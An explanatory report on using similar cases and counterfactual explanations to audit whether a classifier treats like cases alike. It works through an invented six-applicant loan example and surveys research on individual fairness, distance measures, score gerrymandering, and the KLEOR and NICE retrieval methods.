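# Using similar cases and counterfactual explanations to check whether a classifier's decisions are consistent

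## What similar cases and counterfactuals show, and what a consistency check asks

A classifier is a program that sorts people into a few classes, such as loan or no loan, interview or no interview, and high risk or low risk, based on a record of each person's attributes, such as income or years in a job. Many classifiers compute a score from the attributes and compare it with a fixed number called the decision threshold. They accept people who score at or above the threshold and refuse those who score below it.

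Someone checking a refusal can use similar cases and counterfactual explanations to help judge whether a classifier treats like cases alike, but the two are evidence of different things. A similar case, or neighbour, is another real person's record that resembles the one under review, along with the decision that person received. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the record under review that the classifier would have decided the other way.

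### Six loan applicants

Take an invented lender whose classifier computes

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \text{monthly income} - \text{debt} + 2 \times \text{years in job}$$

with income and debt in thousands of euros. The lender accepts anyone who scores 30 or more.

| Applicant | Monthly income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.0 | 10 | 4 | 28 | refused |
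| Ben | 3.2 | 10 | 4 | 30 | accepted |
| Cem | 3.0 | 12 | 4 | 26 | refused |
| Dana | 2.8 | 8 | 4 | 28 | refused |
| Eli | 3.0 | 9 | 6 | 33 | accepted |
| Fay | 3.6 | 14 | 5 | 32 | accepted |

Ana's case is the one under review. The other five form the comparator pool, the set of records from which similar cases come. Ana is two points short, and any one of three changes would make up the difference: a monthly income of 3.2, a debt of 8, or 5 years in the job. Combinations of smaller changes also work, such as an income of 3.1 with a debt of 9, so Ana's refusal has more than one counterfactual explanation.

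Ben's record matches Ana's after the income change. Nobody in the pool matches the other two altered records, so the formula is the only evidence for those.

The lender actually agreed to lend to Ben, with his record. The claim that Ana would have got the loan with a debt of €8,000 is a prediction about the classifier, and it holds only if the lender really runs the formula as described. Suppose the lender had refused Ben, perhaps because a loan officer overrode the program or an older version was in use. The formula would still indicate that another €200 a month is enough for Ana, even though the files would show a refusal for someone with exactly that income. A check could find this problem from Ben's file, but not from Ana's counterfactual explanation. Real neighbours, however, cover only the combinations of attributes found among past applicants.

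The terms in this field are easy to confuse. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, contrast the nearest like neighbour, a close record with the same outcome, with the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest record with the opposite outcome. They call the unlike neighbour a "counterfactual case", although it may be a real person's file. In this report, "nearest unlike neighbour" always means a real record and "counterfactual explanation" an altered one. Ana's nearest like neighbour is Cem. The nearest unlike neighbour is Ben, but it could be Eli if the distance measure (the rule that turns differences between two records into one number) weights income very heavily.

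A semi-factual is a change that leaves the outcome the same. If Ana had earned 3.1, her score would have been 29 and the answer would still have been no. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, compare factual, semi-factual and counterfactual explanations using the example of a driver fined for running a red light. They trace explanation by example to the way courts use precedent, where a past decision governs a new case unless the new case differs significantly.

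### Finding the smallest change

The standard account of counterfactual explanations comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their model sentence tells an applicant that the bank refused a loan because of an annual income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant learns which outside facts the decision depended on and nothing about the program's inner workings, which may involve millions of numbers. To find such a sentence by computer, they solve

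$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

$x_i$ is the original record, $x'$ is a candidate for the altered one, and $f_w$ is the output of the classifier with internal weights $w$. Training sets $w$ by fitting it to a set of records, and this search then keeps $w$ fixed and adjusts $x'$. The target output is $y'$, so the squared term measures how far the candidate's output is from the target, while $d(x_i, x')$ measures how far the candidate is from the original record. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target.

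Ana's record illustrates the effect of $\lambda$. Let $f_w$ be the score, let the target be 30, allow only debt to change, and let $d$ be the change in debt (in thousands) divided by 1.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best candidate is Ana's unchanged record, because the penalty for missing the target is smaller than the penalty for changing her debt. With $\lambda = 1$, the best candidate cuts debt by about €1,670 and scores 29.67. With $\lambda = 10$, the cut is about €1,970 and the score is 29.97, and the cut approaches €2,000 as $\lambda$ increases further.

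The 1.5 comes from the distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest as a first choice:

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The sum runs over the attributes $k$. $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of people's distances from the attribute's median value. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count for less in an attribute that varies a lot across the population. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squaring them as Euclidean distance does, also tends to confine the changes to a few attributes, which keeps the explanation short.

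On the six loan records, the deviation is 0.1 for income and 1.5 for debt. Ana's income change therefore has a length of 2 and the debt change a length of 1.33, so paying off debt counts as the smaller change. For years in the job, the deviation is zero because four of the six applicants have exactly four years, so the formula would divide by zero and needs another scale. Six records are far too few for this statistic, but in larger data too, which change counts as smallest depends on the scale chosen before the search begins.

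Wachter and colleagues encountered this problem with a small neural network they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They searched for the changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. With plain squared distance and race held to its two permitted values, the search returned a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the distance above, the grade-point averages did not change and the explanations became readable. In the sample of three white and two black students, the LSAT score changed for everyone, and race changed only for the black students.

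Race is a protected attribute, meaning that the law or a policy forbids unequal treatment based on it. An explanation that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on it, but the absence of such a change doesn't show that the classifier ignores race. The white students' explanations, for example, left race unchanged even though they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues make this point explicitly and add that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better tool for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

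They also recommend giving a person several counterfactual explanations, since the closest one may depend on something the person cannot change. Starting the search from different random points often produces a varied set, and other methods start from real records.

### Treating like cases alike

The rule behind a consistency check goes back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives it as the requirement that people treat relevantly similar cases in the same way. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which similarities are relevant. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* notes that many thinkers have found the rule empty without a criterion for this. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart included such criteria in his concept of formal justice. According to *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022), that concept combines the command to treat like cases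 alike with the legal criteria for measuring likeness.

This emptiness shows up in practice with classifiers. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, observes that most trained models return identical outputs for identical inputs, at least until someone retrains them. In that sense, they are already consistent. If an auditor counted two applicants as alike whenever their scores were alike, the invented lender would automatically pass the consistency check.

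So the measure of likeness has to come from somewhere other than the classifier. Suppose the lender's formula also took three points off for living in a certain postcode. It would still return the same answer every time for the same record. But an auditor who judged postcode irrelevant, and left it out of the distance measure, could find two applicants at distance zero with opposite decisions. (If the attributes that remain are themselves biased, even this comparison may find nothing.)

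Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the rule its formal version, which now goes by the name of individual fairness:

$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y)$$

The letters $x$ and $y$ stand for two people, and $d(x, y)$ is the distance between them for the task at hand, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier $M$ may involve chance, so $Mx$ is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome person $x$ might get. $D$ is the distance between two such lists, for example statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, statistical distance is the gap between the two people's chances of a yes. The inequality therefore means that the difference in treatment may not exceed the difference between the people.

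Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. One applicant's family is poorer, but the distance measure doesn't include this, and the applicants are 0.01 apart. The classifier gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. This gap of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

Dwork and colleagues do not explain how to obtain the measure $d$. They want it to be public and open to debate, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They concede that justifying access to it is among the most challenging parts of their framework.

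There is a second difficulty, and it bears directly on Ana and Ben. Under the lender's rule Ana's chance of a loan is 0 and Ben's is 1. The gap is as large as a gap can be, so the inequality holds only if Ana and Ben are as different as two people can be. They are €200 a month apart. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove the general result for fixed thresholds. Provided the score responds to changes in the record, then however large a constant one multiplies the distance by, some pair of people will break the condition. (In their setting applicants can pay to improve their records, which moves the jump to a different place without removing it.)

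Their remedy is to draw the threshold at random. If the lender drew it evenly from between 25 and 35, Cem would have a 10% chance, Ana 30% and Ben 50%, so a two-point difference in score would change an applicant's chance by 20 percentage points. That satisfies the inequality for a suitably scaled distance, but few applicants would welcome it. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, point out that a randomised classifier may give the same person different answers on different occasions, which conflicts with another intuition about fairness. They also study drawing a single threshold and keeping it for everybody. Similar people then fare similarly on average over the possible thresholds, but once the threshold is drawn, people just either side of it get different decisions. They prove that some unfairness must remain whenever the draw is from a finite set of fixed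 yes-or-no rules, unless each rule gives all applicants the same answer.

The same problem arises in law. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalise the maxim that like cases should be decided alike. They conclude that it is not vacuous but is more demanding than its supporters suggest, because it would decide far more cases than anyone would want. Fleisher, citing earlier work by Johnson and Jordan, notes that a distance-based version of the maxim would forbid a minimum driving age.

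Taken literally, Dwork's condition rules out every lending cut-off, so a split pair such as Ana and Ben does not prove a fault. It is better to treat the pair as a starting point for checking what separates the two records, whether that difference should matter for a loan, and whether other pairs with the same difference receive the same decisions.

### Consistent, correct, changeable

A refused applicant may want to know whether the lender treated others the same way, whether the decision was right, and what would change the outcome next time. An explanation that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

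Judging consistency requires comparing cases. Ana and Dana both scored 28 and the lender refused both, so it was consistent on that pair. Whether Ana's refusal was correct depends only on the facts about Ana. Philosophers make a similar distinction about justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls justice comparative when what one person is due depends on what others can claim, and non-comparative when it depends only on the facts about that person.

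A decision can be consistent without being correct, and the reverse is also possible. If Ana repaid €2,000 last month but the lender's file still shows the old debt, her true score is 30 and the refusal is a mistake, yet it matches how the lender treated everyone else with the recorded figures. Fleisher gives the extreme case of a college that rejects every applicant. It treats similar applicants alike, but able students still have a just complaint. Conversely, if the lender had quietly approved Dana at 28, Ana's refusal would still follow the published rule, but she would have a grievance because the lender didn't apply that rule to Dana.

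A decision can also be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. Ana may have just signed a contract for a better-paid job that no attribute records, and comparing records cannot make up for that missing fact. Binns uses the term individual justice for the demand to assess a person on the particulars of the case, and argues that even an individually fair model fails it, because everyone with the same attributes gets the same answer.

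Counterfactual explanations are best suited to showing what Ana could change. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for them: helping a person understand a decision, contest it, or alter a future one. Contesting a decision can involve checking whether its data are correct. In the case of the outdated debt figure, an explanation that mentions a debt of 8 shows Ana which entry to check. Using the explanations as advice requires care, because Wachter and colleagues use no causal model and treat the attributes as independent. If Ana gets the extra €200 a month by changing employers, years in the job drop to zero and the score falls to 22. Ana would then need €4,000 a month to reach 30.

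### Counterfactual explanations and counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness is a requirement on decisions, separate from the quality of counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Wachter and colleagues note that they look for altered records on which the decision changes, whereas Kusner and colleagues alter the protected attribute and require the decision to stay the same.

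Kusner and colleagues start from a causal model, a set of equations for how each attribute arises from others and from unobserved background factors. They infer the person's background factors from the actual record, change the protected attribute, such as sex or race, and recompute everything that depends on it. Editing only the entry for sex or race and rerunning the classifier is not enough, because that leaves the dependent attributes unchanged.

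In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. People of a certain race also buy red cars more often, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone doesn't use race, but still charges those drivers more. If one of them had been of another race, they might have bought a car of another colour and paid a lower premium, so the price fails the test.

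Suppose, purely for illustration, that a causal model of the loan applicants implied that Ana would have had five years in the job instead of four if she were a man with the same background. Her recomputed record would be 3.0, 10 and 5, which scores 30, enough for approval. The lender's decision would therefore not be counterfactually fair, even though the formula doesn't include sex. The same record appeared earlier as one of Ana's three counterfactual explanations, where it showed that another year in the job would be enough to get the loan. Under the causal model, it also shows that Ana was refused the loan because she is a woman.

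The stronger reading requires specifying the causal equations, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. They stress that their test differs from comparing different people who share the same attributes. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that anyone applying the test must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to measure their closeness to the actual one. We cannot tell from Ben's file what Ana's record would have been in such a world.

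## Choosing the attributes and the distance measure

Ben counts as a similar case only because somebody decided to compare income, debt and years in the job, and to treat €200 a month as a small difference. A checker has to make choices like these before looking for similar cases, and they can change the result of the check even when the comparator pool and every decision in it stay the same.

Suppose the checker wants to know whether most of Ana's three nearest neighbours got a loan. One way to measure distance is to divide the income difference by €400 a month, the debt difference by €4,000 and the difference in time in the job by two years, and add the results. Differences of these sizes then count equally. A cruder way is to add the raw differences in euros and years. The table gives Ana's distance from each record on both measures, on the raw sum with money in thousands of euros, and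 on a count of the attributes that differ.

| Applicant | Decision | Scaled sum | Raw sum (euros) | Raw sum (thousands) | Attributes that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | accepted | 0.50 | 200 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Cem | refused | 0.50 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Dana | refused | 1.00 | 2,200 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Eli | accepted | 1.25 | 1,002 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Fay | accepted | 3.00 | 4,601 | 5.6 | 3 |

On the scaled sum, the three applicants nearest to Ana are Ben, Cem and Dana. Only one of them got a loan, so Ana's refusal looks consistent with similar cases. On the raw sum in euros, the nearest three are Ben, Eli and Cem. Two of them got loans, so her refusal looks inconsistent. Eli replaces Dana because the raw sum treats a difference of two years in a job the same as a difference of two euros of debt. If the lender records the same amounts in thousands of euros, Dana replaces Eli again, so the choice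 of unit alone can change whether Ana's refusal looks consistent.

### The common measures

Counting the attributes that differ gives the Hamming distance. It suits categories such as housing or type of contract, and anyone can check it by hand. But it ignores the size of numerical differences, so Ben's extra €200 a month counts the same as Fay's extra €600, and Dana and Eli tie for third place. Sorting incomes into bands helps, but the distances then depend on where the boundaries are. For example, a boundary at €3,100 separates Ana from Ben, but one at €3,500 doesn't.

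A checker usually divides each difference in a numerical attribute by a measure of how much that attribute varies. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues, 2024) compares several such measures. Dividing by the range, from the lowest value to the highest, puts every difference between 0 and 1, but one outlier can make the other differences too small. If somebody earning €20,000 a month joined the pool, the income range would grow from €800 to €17,200, and the scaled income differences between everyone else would almost vanish. The shape of the data also matters. In the paper's simulations with 500 records, the average difference after range scaling was 0.09 for a strongly skewed attribute and 0.49 for one with two peaks, so the two-peaked attribute would have about five times the influence. Dividing by the standard deviation narrowed the gap, with averages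 of 0.77 and 1.06 respectively.

Most real datasets mix numbers and categories. Gower's distance is the usual choice for these, and *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) sets out the formula for fairness work. Each numerical difference is divided by the attribute's range, each category scores 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the distance is the average of these values. (The paper also takes the square root, which doesn't change the order of the neighbours.) A single mismatch therefore counts as much as the largest possible difference on a numerical attribute. Suppose Ben owns a home and the other five applicants rent. Ben is Ana's nearest neighbour on Gower's distance if housing is left out, but drops to fourth, behind Cem, Dana and Eli, if it is included.

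Van de Velden and colleagues show how large this tilt can be. Under Gower's rules, an attribute with five equally common categories contributes 0.8 to the distance on average, against about 0.19 for a normally distributed number. Their correction divides each attribute's differences by the average difference between two records, so that all attributes contribute equally on average. They offer this as a more objective starting point for exploring data. In a fairness check, equal influence is still a choice, and nothing about lending implies that housing should matter as much as income. The correction wouldn't help Ben either. Home ownership is rare in this pool, so the average mismatch is small, and dividing by it makes Ben's mismatch count for more.

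Experts can instead set the weights. For example, a loan officer might choose the scales 0.4, 4 and 2 because they consider those three differences equally serious. The advantage is that an applicant or a regulator can read and dispute the weights.

The same scales also follow from the lender's formula, in which €400 a month, €4,000 of debt and two years in the job are each worth four points. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) studies distances derived from a model in this way. It proves that, for a linear score, weighting each attribute by the size of its coefficient gives the tightest measure, within the family it considers, under which the scores are individually fair. This helps with diagnosis because a person can look at the weights and ask whether anyone could defend them. But using the measure to test the same model is circular, so the lender's scores would pass even with the postcode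 penalty imagined earlier.

### Deciding which attributes are relevant

Fleisher argues that nobody can build the right distance measure without first making a moral judgement about what it is fair to consider. Fleisher imagines two universities whose classifiers learn from past admissions. One classifier has learned to prefer white applicants, because being white predicts success well when racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each classifier is individually fair under some distance measure that takes race into account. At the second university, that measure would place a white applicant with a score of 1400 close to a black applicant with 1250. Similarity alone does not explain why one of these uses of race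 is worse than the other.

Fleisher considers the reply that a distance measure is still useful for collecting moral judgements people have already made, and finds it promising. Someone checking a classifier's consistency needs only this from the measure, provided the judgements and the reasons for them are recorded.

In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tried to determine by experiment which demographic attributes are relevant to a similarity measure. They used 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories. In each pair, a model had rated one defendant at low risk of violent re-arrest and the other at high risk. Participants saw the criminal histories, either alone or with race, sex or age added, and said whether the different predictions were fair. The researchers reasoned that if adding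 an attribute made people more willing to accept the different predictions as fair, that attribute made the similarity measure worse.

The 234 participants who passed the attention checks called the split fair 54% of the time with criminal history alone, 56% with race, 54% with sex and 58% with age. None of the differences was statistically significant. The participants' written reasons were more informative. Only 13 mentioned race, and in none of them did the participant use it to defend a split. Participants mentioned age in 66 reasons and used it to defend a split in about 41 of those, often arguing that a younger person has more time to reoffend. One could take this as evidence that age is a relevant difference rather than something that spoils the measure.

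Nguyen and colleagues conclude, mainly on legal and policy grounds, that the measure should include age and sex but ignore race. They imagine two defendants who are identical except for race and get opposite predictions. A measure that ignores race puts them at distance zero and flags the pair, while one that includes race might put them too far apart to be flagged. The same reasoning applies to sex, so treating race and sex differently depends on the kind of moral judgement Fleisher describes, here about which group differences a risk score may fairly use.

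A checker could also ask the people in the files to describe themselves in their own words. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) uses such descriptions to find recorded attributes that are not valid for the person described.

### Learning the measure from human judgements

Experts may recognise similar cases without being able to state weights. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, therefore ask them questions such as "Is Ana more like Ben or Eli?", which are often easier to answer than a request for a number. They assume that the answers come from a Mahalanobis distance, a generalisation of ordinary straight-line distance that gives weights to attributes and to pairs of attributes. They also assume that experts make random mistakes:

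$$\Pr[\text{Ben}] = \frac{e^{d^2(\text{Ana},\text{Eli})}}{e^{d^2(\text{Ana},\text{Ben})} + e^{d^2(\text{Ana},\text{Eli})}}$$

With the scales 0.4, 4 and 2, the squared straight-line distances are 0.25 to Ben and about 1.06 to Eli, so an expert would answer "Ben" about 69% of the time. Ben and Cem are equally far from Ana, so an expert choosing between them would pick each half the time. The algorithm uses the experts' answers to make a rough estimate of the weights, then adjusts them step by step to make those answers more probable. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true weights as the number of people in the data and the number of steps grow.

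That proof depends on the mistakes being random. Fleisher's second objection is that human judgements also contain shared biases, some of them unconscious, which averaging over more people won't remove. If most loan experts see applicants from a poor district as unlike everyone else, collecting more answers will only give a more precise measurement of that prejudice. Fleisher recommends using learned distances alongside group statistics, such as acceptance rates by race, which can reveal a bias that doesn't show up in single pairs.

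The learning method also matters. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected human judgements of reoffending risk and fitted several methods to them. The methods predicted people's ratings about equally well, but some were better than others at predicting new answers about which of two people was more similar to a third.

Psychologists have also disputed whether human similarity judgements can be modelled as a distance. According to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), Amos Tversky rejected the idea in 1977 because the judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a distance can fit them very well if its weights change with the context. A checker therefore has little reason to expect weights learned for loans to carry over to hiring.

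### Where classifiers and people disagree about similarity

Images have no short list of attributes to weight, so a common approach is to compare the numbers a neural network computes just before its final output. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested whether neighbours chosen this way are useful to people. They used 200 pictures of butterflies and moths and 3,166 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. Their ordinary classifiers were right about 97% of the time on both tasks.

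They then asked crowdworkers which of two images looked more like a third, and collected 4,000 answers for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. They used the answers to train a second kind of network to classify the images correctly and to place images close together when people found them alike. In the main test, other crowdworkers saw an image with the nearest example from each class and chose a class without seeing the network's prediction. Some saw randomly chosen examples instead. The table gives the percentage they got right.

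| How the examples were chosen | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's distance | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Distance also trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

On the insects, the accurate classifier's neighbours were worse than random examples. On the X-rays, the two were statistically indistinguishable.

The examples from the opposite class may explain much of this. When people compared the two networks' neighbours from the predicted class alone, they preferred the human-trained network's choice only 53% of the time for insects and 52% for X-rays, and the X-ray result could be due to chance. Ordinary training teaches a classifier to separate the classes but doesn't reward it for preserving resemblances between them. This is a problem when looking for a nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest example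 from the opposite class.

The participants were laypeople classifying pictures, so the percentages don't carry over to loan officers comparing files. But the experiment does distinguish explaining a classifier's decision from judging whether it treated similar people similarly. To explain a decision, examples should be chosen using the classifier's own distance measure. Liu and colleagues warn that examples chosen by a separate network would persuade people rather than justify the decision, so they trained one network both to classify and to find similar examples. Judging whether similar people were treated similarly requires a measure of similarity that people can defend.

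Later work has refined how researchers measure people's judgements of image similarity. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) collected judgements from 473 people at several levels of abstraction and used response times to estimate how unsure they were. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* reports that letting context affect a model's similarity judgements brings them closer to people's.

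### Values with no common scale

Fleisher also argues that some tasks may have no correct distance measure. For example, a college is choosing between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and SAT scores. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and scores 20 points higher. The committee may reasonably remain undecided, even though Claire's new application is clearly better than her old one.

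Let $A$ be an ideal applicant, $B$ Bridget, $C$ Claire and $C^+$ Claire after the retake. If distance from the ideal is to represent the committee's view, then

$$d(A,B)=d(A,C), \qquad d(A,B)=d(A,C^+), \qquad d(A,C^+)<d(A,C)$$

No numbers satisfy all three. Fleisher explains that community service and intellectual achievement are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure covers both. A partial ranking could avoid the problem by leaving some pairs uncompared, but Fleisher notes that it would be less fine-grained and would place weaker limits on how the college treats people. A checker could still compare Claire's two applications, or two volunteers with different grades. The problem is probably smaller for loans, where most attributes bear on one question, whether the person will repay.

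### Gerrymandering the comparison

Choices about scores, attributes and distances also make manipulation possible. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) proves that someone can alter a classifier so that it still satisfies individual fairness while becoming less fair by another standard.

One method changes the scores. If the scores already satisfy Dwork's condition, they will still satisfy it after any adjustment that never widens the gap between two people's scores. For two groups of ten applicants, for example, one such adjustment lowers every score between 28 and 32 to 28 and takes four points off every score above 32.

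| Old score | New score | People in group 1 | People in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| 31 | 28 | 6 | 2 |
| 24 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Both groups start with an average of 27.8. Afterwards, group 1 averages 25.2 and group 2 averages 26.4, although no gap between any two people has grown. Group 1's average falls more because more of its members were in the compressed range.

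Räz also shows that a manipulator can reverse the order within a range, as if folding a strip of paper. Folding at 28 turns a score of 31 into 25 and a score of 29 into 27. The weaker applicant is now ahead, and the gap is still two points. Checking the order of scores would expose the folding but not the compression. Compression might also happen innocently, when a firm sorts scores into bins. Both methods need groups with different score distributions, because a manipulator can't hurt one group without hurting the other when the distributions are very similar.

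The choice of attributes and distance measure can determine whether a classifier passes a test that requires the difference in two people's treatment to be no greater than the distance between them. Suppose the records contain details that identify each person, such as fingerprints, and the distance is 0 for identical records and 1 for all others. Any two people are then at distance 1, and since the difference in their treatment can't exceed 1, every classifier passes. Räz notes that less extreme measures have the same weakness if they put enough weight on details that set individuals apart. At the other extreme, if the records contain only attributes that everyone shares, the classifier has to treat everyone the same.

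Räz considers basing similarity on what the classifier is meant to predict, so that two applicants with exactly the same true chance of repaying must get the same prediction. This restricts the classifier only if many people share the same chance. With detailed records, almost everyone's chance may be different, and the rule would again exclude very little.

A checker can prevent some of this by fixing the attributes, scales and number of neighbours in writing before seeing any decisions. Nobody could then switch from thousands of euros to euros after learning that Eli got a loan. But a measure fixed in advance can still be bad, so it helps to run several defensible measures and report which findings hold under all of them. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), for example, lists fraud detection results under three distance measures side by side. Ben is among Ana's three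 nearest neighbours on all four measures in the first table, so the lender should explain the two decisions whichever measure the checker prefers. The majority decision among the three neighbours changes with the measure, so it is weak evidence for or against consistency.

Neither precaution stops a lender from compressing the scores. Räz recommends guarding against this by combining individual fairness with group measures and, where the order of applicants matters, requiring that it stay the same.

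## Retrieving or generating the cases to show

After fixing the attributes and the distance measure, the checker must choose which cases to show alongside Ana's. The table compares five options. Distances are calculated with the scaled sum from the previous section, which counts differences of €400 a month, €4,000 of debt and two years in the job equally.

| Cases to show | Result for Ana | What they can support |
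|---|---|---|
| Nearest three, whatever the decision | Ben (accepted), Cem and Dana (refused) | How often the lender treated similar people the same way |
| Nearest with the same decision | Cem | That the refusal has a precedent |
| Nearest with the opposite decision | Ben | That there may be an inconsistency |
| A case between Ana and the threshold | Nobody | That the lender also refused someone with a stronger record |
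| Generated counterfactuals | Income of 3.2, debt of 8, or 5 years in the job | How the classifier behaves near Ana's record |

Only the first option can support a claim of consistency by itself, because the search ignores the decisions when it picks the neighbours. A search limited to refused applicants returns refused applicants whether or not the lender is consistent. If the search is limited to accepted applicants, it will also find someone, as long as the lender has ever accepted anyone, so Ben's file matters because it differs from Ana's by only €200 a month.

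The generated records are only predictions about the classifier, so Ana can't cite any of them as a person the lender treated better. They can still reveal a fault, for example if changing only the entry for sex reverses the decision.

### KLEOR: finding a stronger precedent

A less similar case can be more convincing than the nearest one. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, imagine a friend telling you that you are too drunk to drive. The friend is more convincing if they can name someone like you who was over the limit, and more convincing still if that person had drunk less than you. For a refused loan, the equivalent is an applicant with a slightly better record whom the lender also refused.

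KLEOR (Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval) finds such cases using an ordinary distance measure. For Cem's refusal, it works like this:

1. Find the nearest record with the same decision. This is Ana, at a distance of 0.5.
2. Find the nearest record with the opposite decision that is farther from Ana than Cem is. Ben is the nearest accepted applicant but is also exactly 0.5 from Ana, so KLEOR moves on to Eli. This condition is meant to skip accepted applicants who sit among the refused ones.
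3. Among the refused applicants, choose the one closest to Eli. This is Ana again, at 1.25, against 1.75 for Dana.

Cem learns that the lender also refused Ana, who earns the same, has been in the job just as long and owes €2,000 less. Cem can accept the comparison without agreeing on how much weight each factor should have, provided that less debt counts in an applicant's favour.

Two stricter versions add a condition to the last step. One requires the chosen record to be closer to the case under review than the accepted record is, and the other gives priority to records that meet this condition on more attributes. Both also choose Ana. For Ana's own refusal, all three versions return Cem, because no refused applicant scored higher than Ana. Cem owes more than Ana, so Cem's refusal does little to justify hers.

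Cummins and Bridge tested KLEOR on data from 127 people who had taken a breathalyser test in Dublin pubs. Thirty staff and students compared pairs of precedents from different systems. They preferred the simplest version of KLEOR to an older method, which needs hand-made scoring rules, by 27 choices to 2. However, the participants saw only correct predictions and were asked which precedent convinced them more.

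That matches KLEOR's purpose of persuading users that a decision is right. KLEOR uses accepted applicants only to locate the boundary. A checker also needs to search for accepted applicants with weaker records than Ana's. If the lender had accepted Cem, for example, Ana would have a complaint whatever the weights.

Cummins and Bridge also warn that cases near the boundary are the most likely to contain errors, so a lender could end up citing one mistaken refusal to defend another. Showing a single precedent can also hide how close the vote was. In their example, two neighbours with a similarity of 0.4 each outvote one with a similarity of 0.75, by 0.80 to 0.75.

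### NICE: editing towards a real neighbour

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, start from a real nearest unlike neighbour and copy its values into the case under review, one at a time. NICE stands for Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations. Its distance measure ranks records in the same order as Gower's, so if the data include housing and Ben is the only homeowner, Ana's nearest unlike neighbour is Eli. The search then goes as follows:

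1. Find the nearest record that the classifier decides the other way and whose recorded label agrees with the classifier. This is Eli, assuming that Eli repaid the loan.
2. List the attributes on which Ana and Eli differ. These are debt (10 and 9) and years in the job (4 and 6).
3. Copy each of Eli's values into Ana's record separately. Eli's debt brings the score to 29, and Eli's years in the job bring it to 32.
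4. Keep the better change. If the decision is still the same, repeat with the remaining attributes.

The version of NICE designed to make few changes keeps the change that scores 32 and stops, so Ana learns that six years in the job would have been enough. Five would also have been enough, but NICE tries only values from Eli's record. A second version ranks changes by the points they gain per unit of distance. It copies Eli's debt first, but the score of 29 is too low, so it copies the years in the job as well and returns Eli's whole record. The search always succeeds, because in the worst case it returns the neighbour itself. A third version favours records that resemble the training data, and a fourth returns the real neighbour unedited.

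Only the unedited neighbour is evidence of how the lender treated someone. A record that mixes Ana's and Eli's values is generated, even though each value comes from a real person. Brughmans and colleagues expect such mixtures usually to look less like the training data than either original record.

NICE requires the neighbour's label to agree with the classifier because the classifier's decision is then better justified and more likely to survive retraining. This requirement can remove the records that matter for a consistency check. If the lender accepted somebody almost identical to Ana who then defaulted, NICE would skip that person, but Ana could still fairly ask why the lender took the risk on them and not on her. The What-If Tool, an interactive program otherwise very similar to NICE's unedited version, searches the whole training set.

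### DiCE: several different counterfactuals

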